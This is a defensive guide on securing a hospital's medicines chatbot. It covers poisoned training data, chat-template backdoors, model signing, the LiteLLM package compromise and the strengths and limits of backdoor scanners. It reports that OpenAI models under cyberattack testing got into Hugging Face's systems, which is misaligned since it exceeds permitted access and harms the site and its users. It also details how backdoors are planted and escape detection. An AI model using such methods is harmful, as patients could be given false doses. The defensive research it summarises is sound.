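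Source selection is much easier for the hospital, which knows every pharmacist who writes its records. The risk would increase if it bought extra questions and answers from a contractor, particularly if it chose them because they raised test scores. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned datasets that improved a model's benchmark score while adding a backdoor. They did this in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario they tried, with attack success rates of 82% to 100%. Poisoned examples made up 2% to 10% of the data, far more than a cautious attacker would use. Even so, the hospital should not treat a higher test score as evidence that a purchased dataset is safe.

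### Removing copies and rewriting text

Developers routinely remove duplicate documents, which saves computing time and would stop an attacker who posted the same page thousands of times. Removing duplicates did not reduce the number of planted comments that survived in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, where each comment was on a different page. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poisoned documents, so a search for duplicates would have found few to remove. At the hospital, a search for repeated phrases would return far too many results, because hundreds of legitimate records say "take with food".

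Some developers also have a language model rewrite the training text, which can remove a trigger that doesn't affect the meaning. When Wu and colleagues had three commercial models paraphrase poisoned examples, the models removed all the rare words used as triggers and almost all the invisible characters. But a trigger based on the topic of the question survived in more than 99% of examples. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of false claims.

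Rewriting the records is a poor choice for the hospital, since a paraphrase might change a dose and a pharmacist would have to approve every record again. Converting the records to the fixed format the hospital uses for hashing can remove invisible characters without changing the wording.

### Filters that score fluency and loss

A fluency filter uses a language model to measure a text's perplexity, or how unpredictable its words are. It can catch gibberish or an odd string of symbols in the middle of a sentence. Wu and colleagues tested the method on their poisoned examples, setting the threshold to wrongly flag no more than 5% of clean ones. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in a set of multiple-choice questions and none in sets of social media posts and open-ended questions.

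At the hospital, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate would flag up to 1,000 clean records for pharmacists to read. If it caught 2.8% of the poisoned records, the pharmacists would do better to read 1,000 records at random, which would include 5% of the poisoned ones on average.

The filter failed because the poisoned examples were more fluent than the clean ones. The poisoned social media posts had a typical perplexity of 59, against 233 for the clean posts. People write posts full of slang, abbreviations and spelling mistakes, and the examples the attacker chose happened to be more regular.

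A loss filter works in a similar way but looks at the answers. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the expected answer. The filter flags examples whose loss remains high after training, on the assumption that a false answer will conflict with the rest of the data. In the experiment, the model had learned the attacker's pattern so well that the poisoned answers had lower loss than clean ones. Wu and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a filter ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random ranking would score 0.5. The loss filter scored 0.029 on the multiple-choice questions and zero on the other two tasks.

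A score of zero means that the filter separated poisoned examples from clean ones perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order, so flagging low-loss examples would have caught the poison. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help. Defenders don't know in advance which way a particular attack will shift the scores. They could flag both extremes, but that would cause more false alarms. The results come from single training runs, and a model learns this much poison more easily than it would learn ten poisoned records in 20,000. With so few, the loss might stay high and the ordinary filter might work better, but this would need testing before anyone relied on it.

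A filter for pretraining data would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If 2,500 poisoned documents reach the filter and it removes 90% of them, the remaining 250 are as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their attack. The filter still has some value because it forces the attacker to place ten times as many documents, which takes more resources and increases the risk of discovery.

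### Checking claims against a reference

The hospital can also check whether the chatbot's answers are true, which fluency and loss filters do not test. The NYU Langone team built a checker that compares a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The checker caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, and about one in five of its alarms was false (81.3% precision).

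The team used the checker on a model's output, but the hospital could also check its records by having a program compare every dose with a current medicines reference. False alarms would be a bigger problem there because poisoned records would be rare. If the program caught nine of ten poisoned records and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, pharmacists would have to find the nine among about 200 harmless records. That would still take only a day or two. The check would miss records whose answers contain no false claim, like those in the experiment by Tan and colleagues.

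### Reading a sample

A pretraining dataset is too large for people to read. At 250 words a minute, reading the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the 72-model experiment would take about 6,500 people a year. But at two minutes per record, one pharmacist could check all 20,000 of the hospital's records in about four months, and several could do it in a few weeks. A hospital that can't spare the time can read a random sample, provided it understands how much a sample can miss.

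Suppose 10 of the 20,000 records are poisoned and pharmacists read 1,000 chosen at random. Each poisoned record has a 95% chance of being left out. The chance that all ten are left out is about 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%, so the sample includes at least one poisoned record only 40% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the pharmacists would have to read about 5,200 records, more than a quarter of the dataset.

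The table shows the chance of catching at least one of the ten poisoned records, assuming that a pharmacist who sees one will recognise it. A tenfold overdose of a common drug is easy to spot, but a slightly short interval between doses is harder, and an odd phrase in a question may look like a patient's typing error.

| Records read | Reviewer recognises every poisoned record | Reviewer recognises half | Reviewer recognises one in five |
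|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 22% | 10% |
| 5,200 | 95% | 75% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 94% | 65% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 89% |

A reviewer who recognises half of the poisoned records would need to read more than 10,000 records to have a 95% chance of catching one. A reviewer who recognises one in five could read every record and still have less than a 95% chance. To estimate what share its pharmacists recognise, the hospital can plant known errors in the review copy, count how many they find, and remove all the planted errors before training. Giving reviewers a reference book and enough time may help more than enlarging the sample.

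A sample with no bad records is also weaker evidence than it appears. If pharmacists read 1,000 records and find nothing wrong, the hospital can be 95% confident that the dataset contains fewer than about 60 poisoned records, assuming the pharmacists would recognize any they read. That doesn't rule out the roughly 50 poisoned records that Tan and colleagues needed.

The hospital is more likely to find false records if it reads some groups in full, such as children's doses, drugs whose helpful and harmful doses are close, and everything from a new contributor. It should choose the other records to read at random, because an attacker who knew which groups the pharmacists read would put the false records elsewhere. For the same reason, staff should draw the random sample only after the contributors have submitted their work.

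Even a review that finds poisoned records will usually miss most of them, because a sample of 5,200 contains on average between two and three of the ten. When a pharmacist finds one, the hospital should delay training, use its source log to find everything else that came from the same person or file, and read all of it. Testing the finished model for backdoors may reveal poisoned records that still get through. The hospital can also limit the harm without finding the records if it trains several models on separate parts of the data and uses their most common answer to each question.

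## Checking model files and software before installing them

Screening covers only the data that the hospital can read. The hospital also relies on a base model that others trained and packaged, and on software from hundreds of developers it doesn't know. Staff should check the model files and software before installing them, because a malicious file may do damage the first time someone opens it.

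### What a model download contains

A model usually comes as a folder of files, the largest of which hold the weights. A configuration file lists the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers, which the serving software needs before it can use the weights. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The chat template formats a conversation for the model, for instance by marking where the system prompt ends and the patient's question begins. Some folders also contain program code, usually because the serving software does not support the model's unusual design.

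Altering any of these files can change the chatbot's answers. For example, an altered tokenizer could pass a 5 in a patient's question to the model as an 8.

Many people who run models on their own machines use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Providers typically publish only the full-size weights, so users often get GGUF files from volunteers.

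### Formats that can run code

Many older models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can include a call to almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add a call that steals passwords while the model still loads and works normally. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) cites research showing that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing sites, whose security checks missed them.

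A weights-only format avoids this problem. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed in 2022 and made its default in 2023, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A safetensors file contains a list of names and sizes, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the format cannot express a command. An attacker would have to find a bug in the loading program to run code, whereas pickle runs code by design. The Australian guidance says that such formats rarely have significant drawbacks, so the hospital can reasonably refuse anything else. It should also refuse a model that needs its own program code, unless someone has reviewed it.

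The safetensors format protects the computer that loads a model, but not the accuracy of the model's answers, because weights with a backdoor load just like the originals. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware in the weights, where antivirus programs don't usually look, although another program has to extract the pieces before they can run. The format doesn't cover the configuration, tokenizer and template, which are in separate files.

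A GGUF file stores its weights as plain numbers, but the template inside it is a small program. In 2024, a security researcher disclosed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, that allowed a template to run any code on the computer. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. Templates can still add text to the model's input, which is their purpose.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

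Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can create a backdoor by changing only the template, which serving software runs every time a user sends a message. The altered template searched the message for a chosen phrase and, if it found one, inserted an instruction above the operator's system prompt. When the phrase was absent, its output was identical to the original template's.

In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers, and the trigger was an ordinary request to answer precisely. The team tested 18 models with 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: the original or altered template, with or without the trigger. The models averaged 89.6% accuracy with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The trigger or the altered template alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average.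 The wrong answers were fluent; for example, one model replied that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

A patient might type such an ordinary trigger by chance. Changing the serving software would not help, because the attack worked about equally well in the four programs the team tried, since all of them run the template before the model receives the text. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also requires no training.

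The researchers uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face and later removed them. Hugging Face's scans, which check for malware and unsafe file formats, raised no warning; the altered templates contained only ordinary formatting logic. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models. Neither company had committed to a fix when the study came out.

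The simplest defence is to compare the template, line by line, with the one in the provider's release. The attack added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, so a person might overlook them, but a comparison program would not. Fogel and colleagues consider such comparisons impractical on a large scale because many organisations customise their templates, and every customisation would be flagged. That is a smaller problem for the hospital, which has one model and can keep a record of its own changes. An automatic scan for suspicious patterns would suit a large site better, although attackers could disguise the added lines to evade it.

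### How model signing works

A provider can protect every file in the folder, including the template, by signing them together. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, publishes a specification for this that works with any model format. Signing and checking take five steps:

1. List the files. A program hashes every file and writes the file paths and hashes into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
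2. Sign the manifest. One signature covers the whole list, so nobody can change an entry without invalidating it. The signature goes in a separate file, which leaves the model files as they were.
3. Identify the signer. The provider can sign with its own long-term key or through Sigstore, using an existing account such as a Google or GitHub login. Sigstore then issues a certificate that soon expires, which spares the provider from guarding a key for years, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025).
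4. Record the signature in a public log. A provider that finds an entry it did not make can tell that someone has misused its account.
5. Verify at load. The hospital's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a verification command in which the user also states whose signature to expect and which login service that person used.

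The hospital should get the signer's name from the provider's own website or its contract, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with another account and the signature will be valid for that account. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the provider's signature will not match the finished model. The hospital therefore has to verify the base model before fine-tuning it and then sign the result itself.

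Some publishers sign only the weights, which leaves the template open to attack. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) studied one such attack. Signing the complete release and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open sites rarely do so because they expect users to edit templates.

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models across Hugging Face. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but whoever downloads one still has to arrange the signature check. An add-on for Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, can run this check automatically before a model starts. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the specification, reports that Google's Kaggle site is adopting it too.

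Hugging Face has long let users sign the changes they upload. However, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site did not publish users' public keys, so outsiders had to trust its own display of which signatures were valid. Most hospitals choosing an open model today will probably find no signature they can check themselves. They can still download the files directly from the provider's account and record the hashes on arrival.

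### Compressed copies

A provider's signature does not cover the compressed copies that many people run. These copies are made by quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely and can reduce a 16-gigabyte file to about 5 gigabytes. If a volunteer signs the smaller file, the signature shows who published it but not that it came from the provider's weights. To confirm the file's origin, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

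Software developers call a build reproducible if outsiders can repeat it and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, report that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, are reproducible. They also examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough about the publisher's process for an outsider to repeat it reliably. The original weights and other input data were available for as many as 148 of them, but no collection fully described the software build used for compression. Different builds round numbers slightly differently, which can change the finished file.

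With effort, a checker can sometimes work out details missing from the publisher's description. For four collections, Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a standard x86 computer. They could not match the eighth, which came from an older version of the software.

Accepting a near match would be unsafe. In the researchers' tests, scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for the normal differences between untampered builds, and their statistical check failed to detect one targeted edit.

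The hospital can avoid this problem by compressing its fine-tuned model itself and recording the software and settings. It could also leave the model at full size if its servers have enough memory. Repeating the compression cannot reveal a fault already in the provider's weights, so the hospital should also test the exact copy that patients will use.

### Serving software and the LiteLLM compromise

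Serving software relies on many smaller packages, and an automatic update to any of them can bring in malicious code. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. LiteLLM is a popular package that lets a program use many language models through one interface. According to OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the attack followed the theft of a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised.

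The code added to litellm searched for passwords, cloud account keys and other secrets, and sent them to an outside server. Installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger it, according to *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026). Version 1.82.7 did no harm until a program loaded the affected part.

FutureSearch (2026), the outside company that first reported the problem to PyPI, says that version 1.82.8 appeared at 10:52 UTC. PyPI blocked further downloads at 13:38, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a longer period of risk, from 10:39 to 16:00. The malicious versions were probably available for about three hours, but an organisation checking whether it was affected should use the longer period.

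If the hospital's servers had installed the latest LiteLLM at noon that day, the attacker could have obtained the password to the leaflet store and used it to change a dose. The hospital can reduce this risk by pinning its software, which means specifying the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need. It should also record each package's hash, so that the installer rejects a different file with the same version number. LiteLLM listed people who had installed it without pinning a version among those at risk. According to a company statement that janetteguzman (2026) relayed on an HP forum, users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle with pinned packages, were safe.

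Checking who published the package might not have helped, because the attacker had a genuine publishing token. It would have been more useful to check for a valid record of an official build. LiteLLM believes the attacker bypassed its normal release process and uploaded the files directly, so the files could not have come with such a record.

Pinned software also misses security fixes, so somebody has to review updates regularly. The hospital could wait a week before installing routine releases and install urgent fixes sooner. A week's wait would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM.

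### Bills of materials

When news of a compromised package breaks, the hospital needs to know quickly whether it uses that package. A software bill of materials lists every package in a system and its version. Bills of materials for AI, such as CycloneDX's ML-BOM, also list models and datasets. The hospital's list would include the base model and its hash, the signed root of the fine-tuning records, the chat template and the packages the serving software depends on.

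The hospital may have to leave the entry for pretraining data blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% named any training dataset and only 29.6% named a base model, although a model trained from scratch has none to name. A bill of materials helps detect problems only if someone keeps it up to date and compares it with security warnings.

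### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, intruders got into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI later said its own models were responsible, Axios reports in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

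Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). The company also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. In a later account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and contents suggested a connection with the tests OpenAI was running. The intrusion affected no other models, datasets, Spaces or packages that customers use.

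Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it published, but Dubach points out that the intruders gained write access to some systems. The available evidence suggests that nobody altered the hosted models, but it comes mainly from the company's own investigation, which outside specialists supported.

If the hospital had recorded its model's hash before July, it could download the model again and check whether the hash still matches. A hash that appears only on Hugging Face would be weaker evidence, since the intruder might have replaced it too. A provider's signature is more reliable if the provider keeps its signing key outside Hugging Face.

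### An acceptance checklist for the hospital's model

The hospital should first open the model on a separate computer with no internet connection, patient data or passwords. Malicious code that runs there will have little to steal and no way to send it out. Staff can then work through these checks before moving the model to the two servers.

| Check | What it would catch | What it would not catch |
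|---|---|---|
| Verify the provider's signature on all files, and the signer's name | Changes after signing; a copy signed by someone else | A dishonest provider; a backdoor present before signing |
| If there is no signature, download from the provider's account and record the hashes | Changes after the download | Changes before the download |
| Accept only weights-only files and no unreviewed code | Code designed to run on loading | Altered weights or templates; bugs in the loading program |
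| Compare the template, tokenizer and configuration with the provider's originals | Instructions or settings added by a third party | Anything harmful in the originals |
| Scan the files for malware | Known malicious code | New malware; hidden instructions in ordinary text |
| Compress the model in-house and record the settings | Avoids relying on a stranger's copy | Faults already in the full-size weights |
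| Pin every package by version and hash | Unexpected updates; substituted files | Malware or flaws in the pinned version |
| Compare the bill of materials with security warnings | Listed packages with known problems | Unlisted packages; problems nobody has reported |
| Sign the fine-tuned model and verify it at every start | Changes to the files since approval | Errors learned in fine-tuning; changes in memory after loading |

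## Testing a model for hidden backdoors

If someone plants a backdoor during training, the provider signs it along with the rest of the model, so the signature will still verify. To find the backdoor, the hospital's staff have to test what the model does or examine its weights.

Models are usually tested with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark reveals only the faults that its questions cover. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same, so a benchmark would have revealed the tampering only if it included a question about one of the altered facts.

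A benchmark also misses any backdoor whose trigger is not in its questions, and testers cannot try every phrase. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 1,000 years. Planting a backdoor is much quicker. In July 2026, security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear planted one with ten training examples, in about an hour and for less than $100. Cost is not much of an obstacle, though a single demonstration doesn't show how reliably ten examples would work elsewhere.

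A backdoor sometimes shifts a model's benchmark scores. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of that of clean models trained in otherwise the same way. But scores on the benchmark that tests truthfulness differed by up to 10%. They fell when the backdoor stopped the model refusing harmful requests and rose when it made the model add negative opinions. An odd truthfulness score is a reason to look more closely, though the hospital would need a clean fine-tuned model to know what score to expect.

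### With the training data

A tester who has the training data can screen it for planted records and train a second model without the suspect ones. The hospital could fine-tune another copy of its base model using only records that two pharmacists had reread, then ask both models the same questions. Differences in the answers would point to the excluded records. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the base model, because both copies would have it.

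Most testers don't have the data the model was trained on. The hospital has none of the base model's pretraining data, and someone who shares a poisoned model is unlikely to share the poisoned examples too.

### With the weights

Anyone who has the model file can try to work backwards from the model to the trigger, a method called trigger reconstruction. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that does this without any knowledge of the trigger or of the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

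1. Collect leaked text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. It does this under 510 different settings for choosing the next word. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Find repeated strings. A program picks out the character sequences that recur most often in this text.
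3. Score each candidate. The scanner puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Compare answers. The scanner checks how the model responds with and without the highest-scoring candidates.

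The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, which had 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same response and flagged none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It did less well on six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, finding a working trigger in most but not all of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that varied responses are harder to detect. This matters to the hospital because a backdoor that altered doses would produce a different answer for each drug.

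Outside tests have been less favourable. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two. It flagged none of 18 models in which a type of task, such as writing a short verse, set off the planted behaviour, so there was no trigger phrase to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor about Harry Potter would surface when the model wrote freely, and only one of 512 outputs was related to it.

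A tester who knows which bad behaviour to look for can search more directly. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the tester had this knowledge and the model's weights, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. They added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so these figures overstate how well the method would work for the hospital, whose list might not include it. Three methods for constructing the trigger from scratch never succeeded. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

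Jailbreaks also make the ranking less reliable. In one model with 8 billion weights, a typical random token led to harmful answers on 53% of prompts, so a high score was weak evidence that anyone had planted that token. To distinguish planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusals depended on particular weights, and how much each candidate weakened that dependence. Planted triggers weakened it much more than jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates that reduced the measure by less than a fifth removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the real triggers.

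Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, studied a backdoor that makes answers longer, which costs users more when a provider charges by the token. They altered 2% of the training examples that asked for a brief summary. When the trigger was present, summaries of legal cases were six to seven times as long as requested but still accurate, so a reader would have little reason to complain.

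Their detector builds a trigger one token at a time, keeping the candidates that lengthen answers most. It penalizes words such as "detailed", which would lengthen any model's answers. In every setting it caught at least eight of ten poisoned models, and it wrongly flagged 13 of 80 clean ones. Without the penalty it flagged 66 of the 80. For a model the size of the hospital's, finding a three-token trigger and calibrating the detector would take two to three days on one GPU. The hospital could count wrong doses instead of words, but an answer's length is much easier to measure than its accuracy, and the results may not carry over to doses.

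### Reading the model's internal activity

A tester who has the weights can also watch the calculations inside the model as it answers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found that patterns of internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers knew the trigger and could produce as many examples as they liked.

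Detectors can sometimes spot a backdoor without knowledge of its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which simple detectors, built from generic pairs of prompts, recognised when a model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. They recognise a backdoor as it activates, so before installation they help only if a test question happens to trigger it. They may also miss subtler changes. When Sun and colleagues tried a related method on 9,720 answers from models with task-based poisoning, it scored 0.519 at distinguishing answers with planted content from the rest.

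Triggers defined by meaning are also hard to find, because an idea such as "the year is 2028" can be worded in countless ways and a search for one fixed string may miss them all. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the planted behaviour, using the model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A tester may still find one by chance, because these backdoors tend to respond to related topics as well. In one of the *ToxScreen* models, a backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of trials. At the hospital, a backdoor planted for one blood thinner might likewise affect answers about others, so it is worth testing several drugs from each class.

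### With questions only

A deployer that rents its model cannot read the weights, but it may be able to compare the model's answers with those of a clean reference model. *Localize-and-Detect* compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. The researchers poisoned each fine-tuned model to insert a particular name, sentence or kind of word whenever it did one type of task. A medicines chatbot poisoned this way might recommend a certain brand in every answer about children's fevers.

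The method first looks for the task. It gives the fine-tuned model and the base model the same text for each of 141 tasks, compares the probabilities they assign to the next token, and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. Using only the five most likely tokens works about as well as using all of them, which is useful because many rented models provide probabilities for no more than five. The method then collects 90 answers per task from each model. It flags the fine-tuned model if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of that model's answers and none of the base model's.

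The method correctly identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models, two widely used model families. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. It identified the task in 45 of the 53 Llama models that inserted the planted content at least 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models because the phrase "make sure" kept appearing after ordinary fine-tuning. The hospital's chatbot may well have learned to end most answers with "ask your pharmacist", so someone would have to read each flagged phrase before drawing any conclusion.

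The tester must also guess the right tasks to test. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Running all 141 tasks through the second stage doesn't solve this, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Paraphrasing the test instructions also reduced correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the poison itself had less effect.

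The hospital can run this comparison, since its base model is public. It would test for poison in the 20,000 fine-tuning records but not in the base model, because a backdoor there would affect the base and fine-tuned models equally. A deployer that rents a provider's finished model usually has no earlier version to compare it with.

The table shows the four sets of results. Percentages calculated from them are not comparable, because each team tested its method on different backdoors.

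| Study | Models | Detected | False alarms | What the tester had or knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 with a fixed planted response, 13 clean; 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Weights only |
| Hughes and colleagues | 28 combinations of model and attack; 1 to 70 billion weights | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 | No overall rate for clean models | Weights and the feared behaviour; trigger already on the list |
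| Li and colleagues | 200 poisoned, 80 clean; 0.6 to 12 billion weights | 8 to 10 of every 10 | 13 of 80 | Weights, the suspected effect and some clean examples |
| Sun and colleagues | 216 poisoned, 30 clean; mostly 7 to 8 billion weights | 117 of 216 | 1 of 30 | Answers and token probabilities from both models; a task list that included the poisoned one |

### How much a flag means

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a sharing site has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the site holds 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8%, have a backdoor.

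The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of a backdoor. If an unknown contractor had fine-tuned the model and the hospital put that chance at 1 in 20, the same flag would be right almost half the time. At 1 in 1,000, the scanner would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 1,100 clean models to be right that often. None of these studies tested nearly enough clean models to establish such a low rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row, as Microsoft's did.

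A second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, a model that both flagged would have about a 24% chance of containing a backdoor. In practice, the same unusual fine-tuning may cause false alarms in both.

On the same figures, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. That applies only to the kinds of backdoor for which the scanner has a measured 90% detection rate. A scanner that searches for fixed phrases may provide no reassurance about a backdoor triggered by a topic.

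### What to do when a scanner flags a model

The hospital should keep the flagged model away from patients, save a copy of the files and the scan results, and find out why the scanner flagged it. Staff should first run the same scan on the base model and, if possible, on another fine-tuned model they trust. If the scanner flags those too, it may be reacting to the model family or to normal training.

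If the scanner suggests a trigger, staff can ask the model a few hundred questions about medicines, with and without the trigger, and have pharmacists compare the doses. They should also try shortened and misspelled versions of the trigger, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful responses. If a phrase reliably changes the doses, the model is unfit for use, whether somebody planted the fault or it arose by accident.

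Staff can then search the 20,000 records for the phrase. If they find it, they can trace its source, correct the data and fine-tune again. If the phrase also triggers the backdoor in the base model, the fault came from the provider or whoever supplied the copy, and the hospital should report it and choose another model.

Most flags will not lead to a backdoor, and the hospital will then have to weigh a small remaining risk against the effort of switching models. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes discarding the model as the main recourse after a flag. For a volunteer's compressed copy, that is sensible even if the chance of a backdoor is only 1.8%, because replacing the copy takes little more than a download. Discarding would be a poor rule for a model that the hospital had spent months preparing, especially as the replacement might set off the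 same false alarm.

### Removing a backdoor

Further training often fails to remove a backdoor from a model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, used four kinds of trigger to plant backdoors that made models rude or unhelpful. They then trained the models further on 128 clean examples. A Llama model with 7 billion weights still gave rude answers in 80% to 95% of trials with three of the triggers. With the fourth, which was based on writing style, the rate fell from 84% to 2%. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which safety training against bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect.

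Kim and Lee's own method works better, but the defender must control the original fine-tuning. The defender adds four triggers of its own to the training data, each linked to a string of random words. The model learns to treat the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers in partly the same way. A second round of training teaches the model to ignore the defender's triggers, which also weakens the attacker's. In their main tests on two models, this cut the share of trials in which each attack worked to below 4%. But the method is fragile. When Kim and Lee used six triggers instead of four on a smaller model, the attacks worked in 39% to 97% of trials.

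A backdoor is easier to remove once the defender has recovered its trigger. Li and colleagues inserted the recovered phrase into a few hundred clean examples, kept the correct answers, and briefly trained the model on them. The real trigger then produced answers 100% to 114% of the normal length, compared with 164% to 727% before. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which could supply the phrase for this kind of repair. The hospital would still have to check that the repair had removed the behaviour and not just the response to one wording.

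Pruning, which removes parts of the network, is based on the assumption that a backdoor occupies a small area the model can do without. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this in backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. With 90% of the network gone, the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet their answers were negative in 61% to 81% of trials, up from 46% before pruning. That loss of knowledge would be unacceptable in a medicines chatbot even if pruning removed the backdoor.

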